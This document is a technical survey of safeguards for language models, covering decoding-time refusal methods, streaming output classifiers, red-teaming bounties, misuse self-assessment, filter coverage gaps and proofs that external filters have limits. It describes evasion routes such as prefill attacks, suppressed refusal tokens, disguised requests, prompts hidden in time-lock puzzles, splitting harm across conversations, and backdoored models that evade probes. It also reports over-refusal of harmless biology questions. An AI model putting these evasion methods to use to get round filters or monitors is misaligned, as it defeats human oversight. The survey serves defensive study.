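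The user waits for the first 40 tokens, and for another 40 at each retry. The average wait was 57 tokens, or about two retries for every five replies. A larger buffer improved safety more than extra retries did. The harmful rate reached about 1 percent at an average wait of 120 tokens, with some loss of quality. Running the classifier adds further computation. A lighter version rolls back once, then keeps the intervention on for the rest of the reply without further checks. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it reduced the harmful rate to 3.5 percent and the wait to 40 tokens, but quality fell to 45.4. Hu and colleagues tested one model on one set of questions and did not test jailbreaks designed to get past the classifier.

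### Asking the model again in the middle of a reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* gives the model further chances to refuse while it is writing a reply. In refusal training, the refusal nearly always comes right after the control tokens that open the model's turn. The method inserts these tokens again at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, in a temporary copy of the conversation. The model then writes up to 20 tokens as though it were starting a new reply. If they contain a refusal, the system sends the refusal to the user and stops. If not, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

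Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, refused less than 25 percent of the time when the experimenters started its response with 100 tokens of harmful text. Inserting the role markers restored its refusal rate to over 95 percent, even after 500 harmful tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the unprotected model refused at most 1.3 percent of the time after 500 tokens, and the inserted markers raised this to between 79 and 94 percent on four sets of requests. The training method of Qi and colleagues reached only 47 to 61 percent after the same number of tokens. A model with weak refusals gains less, since the markers can only bring out a refusal it has already learned.

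With checks every 100 tokens, the model generates one token of temporary replies for every five tokens of the real one. A second version avoids this extra generation by using a probe on the model's internal vectors at the inserted markers. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to write one token, while an external classifier needed nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token reply. The probe detected at least 99.7 percent of Gemma's harmful replies to four sets of requests, and about 90 percent after harmful fine-tuning.

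These scores may be somewhat inflated. The same deliberately misaligned GPT model generated the harmful text for both training and testing the probe, so the probe could have learned that model's style. The jailbreak results are better evidence because the defended model wrote its own replies. With checks every 25 tokens, the probe reduced attack success on Gemma from over 50 percent to about 2 percent. But the researchers counted a jailbreak as stopped if any check caught it, and a user may already have read some harmful text by then. A buffer like the one in CARE would prevent this but delay the output.

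During normal replies, the inserted markers caused false refusals on 6.2 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the probe did so on 0.4 percent. Gemma already refused 14.0 percent of these prompts without any defence. Neither the markers nor the probe can lower that rate, because both can only stop replies.

### Who controls decoding

All these measures are part of the program that runs the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can write a sampling loop that omits the safer model, the classifier or the inserted markers, and so restore the original behaviour without further training. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this and recommends its method for services whose operator controls how the model runs.

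A provider can also give developers some of that control. Anthropic used to advertise prefill, which let developers write the beginning of Claude's reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role play. These uses are legitimate, but prefill also lets a user choose the opening words, which refusals depend on most. The test on Claude Sonnet 4 relied on this same ability.

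Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from a company that makes software for AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support prefill. According to Anthropic's current documentation, these models return an error if a request ends with a partly written reply. This takes a convenient tool away from developers, but it also prevents outsiders from using prefill to start a harmful answer. Settings that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens involve the same trade-off, because a user could lower the scores of words used in refusals.

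### Training a model for altered scores

If someone else may control the scores, a developer can try to train a model that stays safe even when it can't refuse. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a related, harmless question instead of the harmful one. Asked how to steal from a museum, a trained model describes how museums protect their collections. An attacker can't block this reply by suppressing phrases such as "I cannot", because it doesn't contain them.

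The training data combined 100 harmful requests with 34 compliant openings, giving 3,400 examples. Each example has a preferred reply y⁺ that deflects and a rejected reply y⁻ that does what the request asks, and both start with the same opening. The model therefore learns to choose between them after it has already appeared to agree. The loss is

L = −log σ( β log p(y⁺|x) − β log p(y⁻|x) ) − λ log p(y⁺|x)

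The first term resembles DPO but leaves out the comparison with the model before training. The second, weighted by λ, makes the deflecting reply more likely in absolute terms, which seems to matter a great deal. Attacks that altered the scores of Llama 3.2 3B succeeded 72.6 percent of the time after ordinary DPO on the same data, compared with 8.5 percent after training with this loss.

| Attack success under altered scores | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
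| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 92.6% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Strategic Deflection | 34.9% | 8.5% | 13.1% |

On Llama 2, the deeper refusal training of Qi and colleagues left the rate at 59.4 percent, probably because an attacker can suppress later refusals as well as the first. The deflecting models lost little general ability. Their scores fell by one or two points on a short knowledge test and rose by two to six on a test of truthfulness. They also kept most of their ordinary refusals, although Llama 3.2 refused 85.6 percent of plain harmful requests, down from 95.8 percent.

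The attack in this experiment forced an opening very similar to those in the training data, so an attacker who altered the scores differently might do better. Rachidy and colleagues also tested general ability on standard questions, but not on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Users can easily tell when a model wrongly refuses such a request, but they may not notice when it deflects by answering a different question.

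Strategic Deflection moves the defence from the sampler back into the weights. Someone running a downloaded model can't remove it by changing how tokens are chosen, but they can still undo it with further training.

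## Output filters

An output filter can judge whole sentences instead of single tokens. But if it checks a reply only after the model finishes, the user may already have read everything, and holding back the reply until then makes the user wait. A streaming classifier avoids both problems by scoring the reply at every token and stopping it once the score passes a threshold.

### From written rules to a score for every token

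Anthropic built such a system to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a constitution, a list of rules in plain English about what the filter should stop and allow. The paper's sample rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. The question about household cleaners is therefore allowed.

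A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, with harmful and harmless replies. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data without retraining Claude.

The output classifier is itself a fine-tuned language model, with an added linear layer that gives a score at each token. Its training examples carry one label for the whole reply, y, which is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The loss is

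L = λ · L_text + Σₜ ℓ(y, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the full reply will be harmful. The term ℓ is −log pₜ for a harmful reply and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so the classifier learns to make the right prediction as early as it can. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and it discourages the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

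A service that has cut off a reply can't undo that decision. Sharma and colleagues got better results when they accounted for this in training by replacing each estimate pₜ with the highest estimate so far. If the raw estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, training uses 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. In a harmless reply, the false alarm at the second token then raises the classifier's loss at every later token too.

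With a threshold of 0.6, the service would stop this reply at the second token, but the user would already have seen the first. The software around the classifier can make such leaks much worse. During testing, a flaw in Anthropic's implementation let people receive up to 128 more tokens, about a paragraph of text, after the classifier had flagged a reply. One report looked like a complete defeat of the classifiers until the researchers found the flaw.

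The 2025 system also had a separate classifier for prompts. It blocked harmful requests before Claude answered, including requests for disguised answers.

### What the first attackers found

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question, because they expect an untrained person trying to build a weapon to need detailed answers at most of the many steps. Such a person also can't tell which answers are wrong. A trick that extracts one answer is therefore of limited use to them, but a universal jailbreak removes the safeguard altogether.

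The researchers invited 405 people, some experienced at breaking models, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Language models graded each answer against a checklist of the details a useful answer would contain. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When an answer needed about as much detail as the unguarded model's to count, nobody got more than six.

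The classifiers that people attacked for thousands of hours refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The moderate overhead usually quoted for the 2025 system, 23.7 percent more computation and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic, was measured on a later set of classifiers built on a smaller model. In automated tests, a model guarded by that later set refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the unguarded model.

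### Reading the reply together with the request

Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design further and found weaknesses in both of its classifiers. The output classifier received the reply without the request, so it could miss a reply whose harmful meaning depended on the request. The input classifier checked the request before Claude replied, but some requests were recognisably harmful only once the reply had begun.

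Disguising a request or an answer makes the model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect by having Claude Opus 4 answer graduate-level science questions under two similar attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. The first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. An attacker who gets past the filter may receive much worse answers, and an untrained one may not notice. But Cunningham and colleagues took the gap between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could probably find others that reduce accuracy less. Neither attack used disguises that make sense only next to the request, so those disguises could affect accuracy differently.

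The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then reads the reply in small batches of tokens, with the prompt still in context. They used their existing input classifier for this without special training. It was larger than the old output classifier, so reading every reply with it increased the system's computation by about half.

### A cheap first stage

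Almost all traffic is harmless, so running the expensive classifier on every exchange wastes most of the effort. A cascade sends all exchanges to a cheap classifier and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive one. The average cost of an exchange is then

c = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In the first version by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 percent. If c₂ is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77 percent of it.

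The natural next saving was to make the first stage nearly free. In the final version, a probe on Claude's internal activations does this job and passes on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, for an average cost of 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. For these exchanges, the system combines both scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4, z is −0.7, which corresponds to a 33 percent probability of harm. The classifier can correct a false alarm from the probe but not a miss, because it only receives exchanges that the probe flags. The probe therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because a flag only triggers a second check.

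Participants red-teaming these systems worked on eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost relative to old system | Ordinary traffic refused |
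| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old system, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7 percent more computation. If the old system added about as much, the final one adds less than 1 percent.

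The new architecture accounts for only a small part of the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent. The rest of the drop came from something else, perhaps better training or a different way of measuring. The final system also refuses slightly more ordinary traffic than the two intermediate ones.

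The evidence for greater robustness is moderate because the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no stronger than the old system, a result at least as good as 2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries would occur about a quarter of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a result that luck alone would produce less than one time in twenty. This calculation makes the generous assumption that every query is an equal and independent attempt. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

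Attacks that worked on all eight questions also became rarer. Four of the 13 attacks on the old system got it to answer all eight with at least half the detail, and finding one took 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours to find. The final system had none in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and its single serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

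A bounty programme tests a filter only against the people who join it. No participant found an attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort, according to a footnote in the paper. The final system's results come from the same kind of programme, so they don't show how well it would resist those experts.

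### An open filter and its shortcut

Anthropic does not publish its classifiers, so other developers need filters of their own. Most open ones read only finished replies. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, present an open streaming filter with 0.8 billion weights, small enough to run beside another model. It reads the prompt and the reply and gives a probability of harm pₜ at each token of the reply. The service stops the reply at the first token where

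pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ and pₜ ≥ 0.70

The filter allows a score of 0.8 between two low scores, but it stops the reply after a 0.75 followed by a 0.72, or after a single 0.98.

Lenin and colleagues chose this rule so that the filter could stop a harmful answer of only one to three tokens. They argue that rules based on averages over a window miss such answers, and that the problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain few of them. Anthropic's probe averages its scores over a window. This probably matters little for Anthropic, since useful weapons instructions are long, but a general-purpose filter also has to catch harmful one-word answers such as "yes".

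The two projects also label training data differently. Sharma and colleagues train the classifier to predict the label of the whole reply at every token. Lenin and colleagues mark the point where the harm begins, label everything before it safe and everything after it unsafe, and give extra weight to the tokens near the boundary. If a reply opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives the procedure anyway, they label it unsafe only from the start of the procedure.

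However, only 2.2 percent of the unsafe replies in their first training set of 478,532 replies contained any safe text before this boundary. A filter could do well on this data by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply, and the first version did that. Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9 percent of the pairs. Random guessing would get both right in 25 percent of pairs, and a filter that looked only at the prompt would never get both right because it would give them the same verdict. The low score is therefore strong evidence that the filter relied on the prompt.

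To correct it, they wrote 106,043 further replies aimed at the filter's mistakes. About half were unsafe, and in half of those the harm began partway through. They trained a copy of the filter on these replies and averaged its weights with the original's. On six English benchmarks, the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38 percent. The new F1 score was 2.6 points above that of the best other streaming filter and about level with those of the best filters that wait for the whole reply, which have five to ten times as many weights. A second version covers 17 languages and scored 83.1 on a multilingual test, 5 points above the next-best filter.

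Exchange classifiers also read the prompt with the reply, which helps them detect some disguised harmful replies but leaves them open to the same shortcut of classifying the prompt instead of the reply. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues began as an input classifier, so it may well rely on the prompt. For questions about weapons, that would mainly cause false alarms, such as blocking a safe, educational answer because its subject sounds dangerous.

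HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply when one H100 graphics processor checks 64 replies at once, which a small company can afford. However, HaloGuard's F1 scores come from fixed benchmarks and don't measure how well it resists people who keep adapting their attacks. A published filter is also easier to attack, because anyone can study it privately before trying a service that uses it.

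### Flagging misuse after the reply

Some misuse is hard to define in advance, and a company may not want to block replies on a vague suspicion. Anthropic therefore also has Claude assess the safety of its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, in which the system adds a short instruction after each reply asking Claude for an assessment. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is at stake and whether it refused. It also gives a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

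The assessment takes little compute because the conversation is already in the KV cache, so Claude has to process only the instruction and write a few tokens. A separate model of similar ability would have to read the whole conversation first. The assessments should also improve with each new Claude model, whereas a small external classifier can fall behind the model it monitors.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94 percent of those it ranked as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude misuse that both missed. A 1 percent false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, since it would stop 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, but it is more tolerable for a list that staff can sort by priority.

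Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse since June 2026 that other methods missed, and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. It can't prevent the first harmful answer, because the user has already received it by the time Claude makes the assessment. The self-assessment instruction is also in the same context as the user's text, like a safety rule in a prompt, so a prompt that has misled Claude about a request may mislead its assessment too. This is a good reason to use self-assessment alongside an external filter rather than in place of one.

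### Whether the filter or the model refused

A filter can refuse very little traffic overall and still heavily burden a small group of users. If one exchange in a thousand were about laboratory biology and the filter stopped half of those, it would refuse only 0.05 percent of all traffic, but the model would be nearly useless to biologists.

BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures this burden directly. It has 542 prompts, written by subject experts with doctoral-level training and sorted by risk. It scores a model on the share of hazardous prompts it refuses and the share of harmless and borderline biology questions it answers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs on models already in use.

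Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the harmless and borderline questions on October 29, 2026, and 56.7 percent a week later. It refused about 99 percent of the hazardous prompts both times. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered more of the harmless questions (97 to 99 percent) but refused fewer of the hazardous ones, and its refusal rate on those fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent between early October and early November.

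A filter's refusals can be told apart from a model's, though a user may see little difference. The model writes its refusals as text, whereas a filter's blocks come from the provider's programming interface. SecureBio traced the changes in both Claude and Grok to the number of such blocks, so the companies had changed their filters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier gone from refusing 46 percent of hazardous prompts to refusing 74 percent. That rise also seems to have come from a new or stricter filter, since nearly all of the model's refusals changed from text to blocks.

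Providers can adjust a filter within days, without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one such revision. The company rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version stops far fewer harmless biology requests. Providers can also loosen a filter just as quickly, and the test results they publish at release can soon be out of date.

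Claude Fable 5 launched with a strict filter that was later revised. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter triggered the filter by asking "What is protein?", though the same question later got a normal answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes how Anthropic passes flagged requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and informs the user. After a false alarm, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Anthropic at first also weakened Fable's answers about training advanced language models without telling users, so they couldn't report false alarms. It began to disclose this after strong criticism.

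False alarms may also send people to models without filters. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher asked several models how a chemical treatment breaks open mammalian cells in clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and every open-weight model answered. The colleague who wrote the question, an expert in the method, scored the answers from two of the open models at 85 percent and the answer from Opus 5 at 75 percent. One complete answer from an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost 5 cents, about twice the cost of Opus 5.5's refusal. The test used one question and one judge, and it took place in September, before the improvement that SecureBio recorded. It still suggests that the block protected nobody, since the researcher immediately got the information from other models.

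An effective filter can also hide a weakness in the model behind it. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, some with the biology filter switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that included requests for help getting around the safety screening of DNA orders. With the full safeguards, every version refused all of these requests. Without the filter, an early version refused only 2.1 percent, although earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions. Anyone who tested only the complete product would have missed this. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filter.

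### Traffic that never reached the filter

A provider can leave some traffic unfiltered on purpose, for example by turning classifiers off for vetted researchers. It can also do so by mistake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed an accidental gap. Anthropic began using biological-weapons classifiers to protect its models in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges over eleven months.

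The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges left no record to review. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, many so loosely that, by Anthropic's own account, even the less capable of the attackers it plans for could probably have been hired.

This was a failure of what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. Red-teaming the classifiers could not have revealed it, because every test query went through them. Cunningham and colleagues measured a 0.05 percent refusal rate in December 2025, while the gap was open. The contractors' unfiltered exchanges outnumbered the attacks on the final system by more than 600 to one.

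Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful had both legitimate and potentially harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

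That conclusion is plausible, because most of the conversations were short and nearly all of the flagged ones had an innocent explanation. But it relies on a classifier that examined the human side of each conversation, and Cunningham and colleagues had shown that some harmful requests are hard to recognise until the model replies. Nobody could check the original alarms, since the system had not recorded them. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely. Its February assessment of the risk from its models had overlooked these platforms, and it corrected the rating from very low to low.

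In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, without its biological classifiers. An outsider's tip revealed the access in April 2026, and Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it.

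## Proofs about the limits of external filters

A filter that receives every exchange still has to recognise harm in it, and red-teaming shows only whether particular people managed to get past the filter. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no fast filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

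### What the theorems cover

In these proofs, a prompt filter is a program that takes a prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Its designers can train it on real data and query the model during training, but once deployed, the filter has no access to the model's weights. It must also accept nearly all harmless prompts, which rules out the trivial filter that rejects everything. The harmless prompts come from a generator G, a program that represents honest users and can produce a great many different prompts.

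The main theorem is that, for any such G and any language model M, there exist a modified model M′ and a second generator G′, which writes disguised harmful prompts, with three properties. First, M′ responds to a disguised prompt almost exactly as M would respond to the plain version. Second, M′ almost always behaves like M on prompts from G, so ordinary testing wouldn't expose it. Third, no filter that is much faster than M′ can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G.

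The theorem excludes filters that are "much faster" than the model, meaning that they take fewer than about t^ε steps, where t is roughly the number of steps the model takes per token and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would exclude filters that take fewer than about a million. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, cites Llama Guard 4 as evidence that real filters are weaker than the models they guard, because it has about 12 billion weights and guards much larger models. That is a different kind of gap from the one in the theorem. A filter with a hundredth of the model's computing power would take ten billion steps in the same example, and the theorem would not exclude it.

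The 2025 paper also proves three related results. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Theorem | Filters it excludes | Cryptographic assumption | Special conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt filter | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | A specially built model |
| Prompt filter, secret key | All efficient filters | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | The model shares a secret with the attacker |
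| Prompt filter, public key | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists | The model publishes a key and keeps its secret counterpart |
| Output filter | All efficient filters, even slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | A specially built model and measure of harm |

Another theorem extends the main result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. It assumes that generated text can carry a watermark, or hidden mark, that survives the kinds of edits the filter may make.

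### How the proofs work

A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of work. The version that Ball and colleagues use dates from 1996 and depends on the calculation

s = r^(2^t) mod n

To find s, a computer squares r, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times. The number n is the product of two large primes, which the puzzle's maker knows and can use to find s faster. Everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. Nobody has proved this, but decades of experience support it. A large quantum computer would break this version, though cryptographers have since built puzzles on a problem that may resist quantum attacks.

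The main proof uses the puzzle to hide a prompt. It represents the chance variation in what an honest user writes as a string of random numbers. G′ replaces this string with a locked message that looks random to anyone without time to open it. The resulting prompt therefore looks honest to a fast filter, but M′ has enough time to open the message and follow it. A fast filter that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart could also tell a locked puzzle from random numbers, which the proof assumes it cannot do.

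For output filters, the model hides the locked message in its reply, and the message is unlocked later, when harm is measured. This measure represents the reply's eventual effects in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can check in advance. The measure is allowed far more computing time than either, so the filter fails even when it has more computing power than the model.

Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text. Weapons instructions are probably closer to the easy case, because an expert can usually judge them by reading.

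### What remains unproved

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters designed without access to a model's architecture and weights cannot make it safe on their own. They write that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The 2026 version adds that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability, and that government auditors should have access to a model's internals.

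The conclusion holds for anyone who wants a guarantee that covers every possible model, such as a regulator certifying a model it can't inspect. It is weaker for a company that trained its own model and has no reason to think it contains a hidden mode. *Lecture 18* (2026), Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes on a lecture by Gluch, points out that M′ is a newly constructed wrapper around M, so the theorem doesn't show that a given deployed model is vulnerable. The formal proof even gives M′ a list of the harmful prompts it should obey. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system.

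Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ is contrived, but they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't tell us how difficult it would be to attack an ordinary model.

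Experiments provide some evidence about how much effort an attack takes. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small open filters, which let through 34 and 79 percent of them. These prompts contained no puzzles, so the filters failed for more ordinary reasons than the one the theorem describes. Quanta Magazine reports a later study that obtained forbidden answers from several commercial models by exploiting the gap in power between model and filter. Low-effort attacks have therefore worked on some deployed systems, but this is an experimental finding and doesn't follow from the proofs.

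### Harm divided into harmless parts

A filter can also fail when it judges every exchange correctly. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a harmful text w as a structure S filled with parts:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A malicious program can be made up of functions that each have ordinary uses. A user who knows the program's structure can ask for each function in a different conversation and assemble the program afterwards. Each function is harmless by itself, so even a perfect check on single exchanges would allow them all.

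The harm comes from combining parts spread across several exchanges, and a check that processes one exchange at a time never receives the other parts. The argument therefore applies equally to prompt filters, output filters, classifiers that read the whole exchange, and probes. It does not rely on cryptography or assume that the filter is weak.

Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of a filter that permits only two different replies. Each reply can still carry one bit of information, so a long enough series of them can in principle convey anything. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 exchanges. Only a filter that permits a single reply to everything would prevent this.

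They also acknowledge that the user must already know how the parts fit together. A model that can print the alphabet has supplied the parts of every English text, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to arrange them. Dividing a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions takes expertise, so the argument matters less for the untrained attackers that Anthropic's classifiers mainly target than for people who already know most of what they need.

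A second argument in the paper is that if a model can apply any reversible code and the user may know how to reverse it, any reply could encode a harmful text. A check that sees only the reply must then permit everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues note that this proof doesn't cover checks that also see the prompt. The output theorem of Ball and colleagues covers such checks and doesn't require the model and the user to share a secret code.

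### More computing power for the filter

The main theorem assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model, so a provider could avoid its limit by making the filter equally strong. Marinov and Fitzgerald give two reasons why this may not help. If a trustworthy filter were as capable as the model, the provider could use it in place of the model. If the filter weren't known to be trustworthy, the provider would face the same alignment problem with the filter. Ball and colleagues raise the first objection to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals, to guard more agentic systems.

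Neither reason is decisive. A company might trust a system to give verdicts without trusting it to act, and a strong check can take little extra compute if it reuses what the model has already computed, as Anthropic's self-assessment does. But the output theorem would still apply, because it covers filters stronger than the model.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, challenge the output theorem by rejecting its malicious model, M′. In the proof, a covert channel that the filter can't detect connects M′ and the measure of harm. They require an AI system to meet its specification when nobody is attacking it, and M′ violates this requirement. They prove that if a model securely meets one requirement and a filter securely checks another, the pair securely meets both. They expect the filter to be about as complex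 as the model.

This proof assumes that a secure filter exists, so it shows that the combination is sound but not how to build its parts. No one could confirm that a model meets the specification by reading its replies either, because replies from M′ look the same as replies from M.

### Access to the model's internal states

Ball and colleagues assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that this lack of access is perhaps the most important limitation of external guards. Access should help against the attack in the main theorem, because M′ has to recover the hidden prompt before it can follow it. The recovered prompt must therefore appear somewhere in the model's computation, where a probe might detect it without solving the puzzle.

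Even a defence with access to a model's internals can fail if somebody built the model to deceive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, under a strong cryptographic assumption, no defence can work for certain classes of program if an attacker deliberately engineers the worst possible backdoor. Critics may object that ordinary training wouldn't produce such a backdoor by accident, an objection that also applies to M′. The paper hypothesises that standard safety training can fill the attacker's role, in which case no deliberate sabotage would be needed.

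### Monitoring across conversations

Splitting a request works because the filter checks each exchange separately. Glukhov and colleagues propose treating misuse as a security problem, with measures such as user monitoring and access controls. A monitor with access to a user's whole history could detect that several harmless-looking requests are parts of a harmful one, and 16,000 unusually similar exchanges from one account would be easy to detect.

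Three ordinary questions spread over a month would be much harder for a provider to connect. Glukhov and colleagues accept that checks that use several sources of information remain vulnerable to splitting, and they report no test of monitoring. A provider's records also don't include what a user learned from another company's model or from an open-weight model. Monitoring therefore can't rule out splitting, though it makes it riskier and more work for the user. It also reduces everyone's privacy to some extent.

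### Accepting some error

A provider can also accept a filter that sometimes fails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks the rules.

A perfect filter would provide an algorithm for deciding whether any given text is forbidden. The algorithm would search through prompts and random choices until the model produced that text, which always happens eventually, and then run the filter on it. No such algorithm exists for a rule like "never output a program that does harm when run", so no perfect filter exists for that rule either. Any filter that blocks every violation of such a rule must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

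Because real replies have a maximum length, a perfect, finite list of forbidden replies exists in principle, but it would be far too long to use. Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. A filter could misjudge infinitely many possible texts and still make almost no mistakes on the texts people actually request. They recommend that policies specify how much error is acceptable, under what pattern of use and against what adversary.

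The theorems of Ball and colleagues show why it matters to name the adversary. A fast filter can barely beat chance on prompts from G′, so even one with a low error rate on ordinary traffic gives no protection against someone who can produce such prompts for the model in use.

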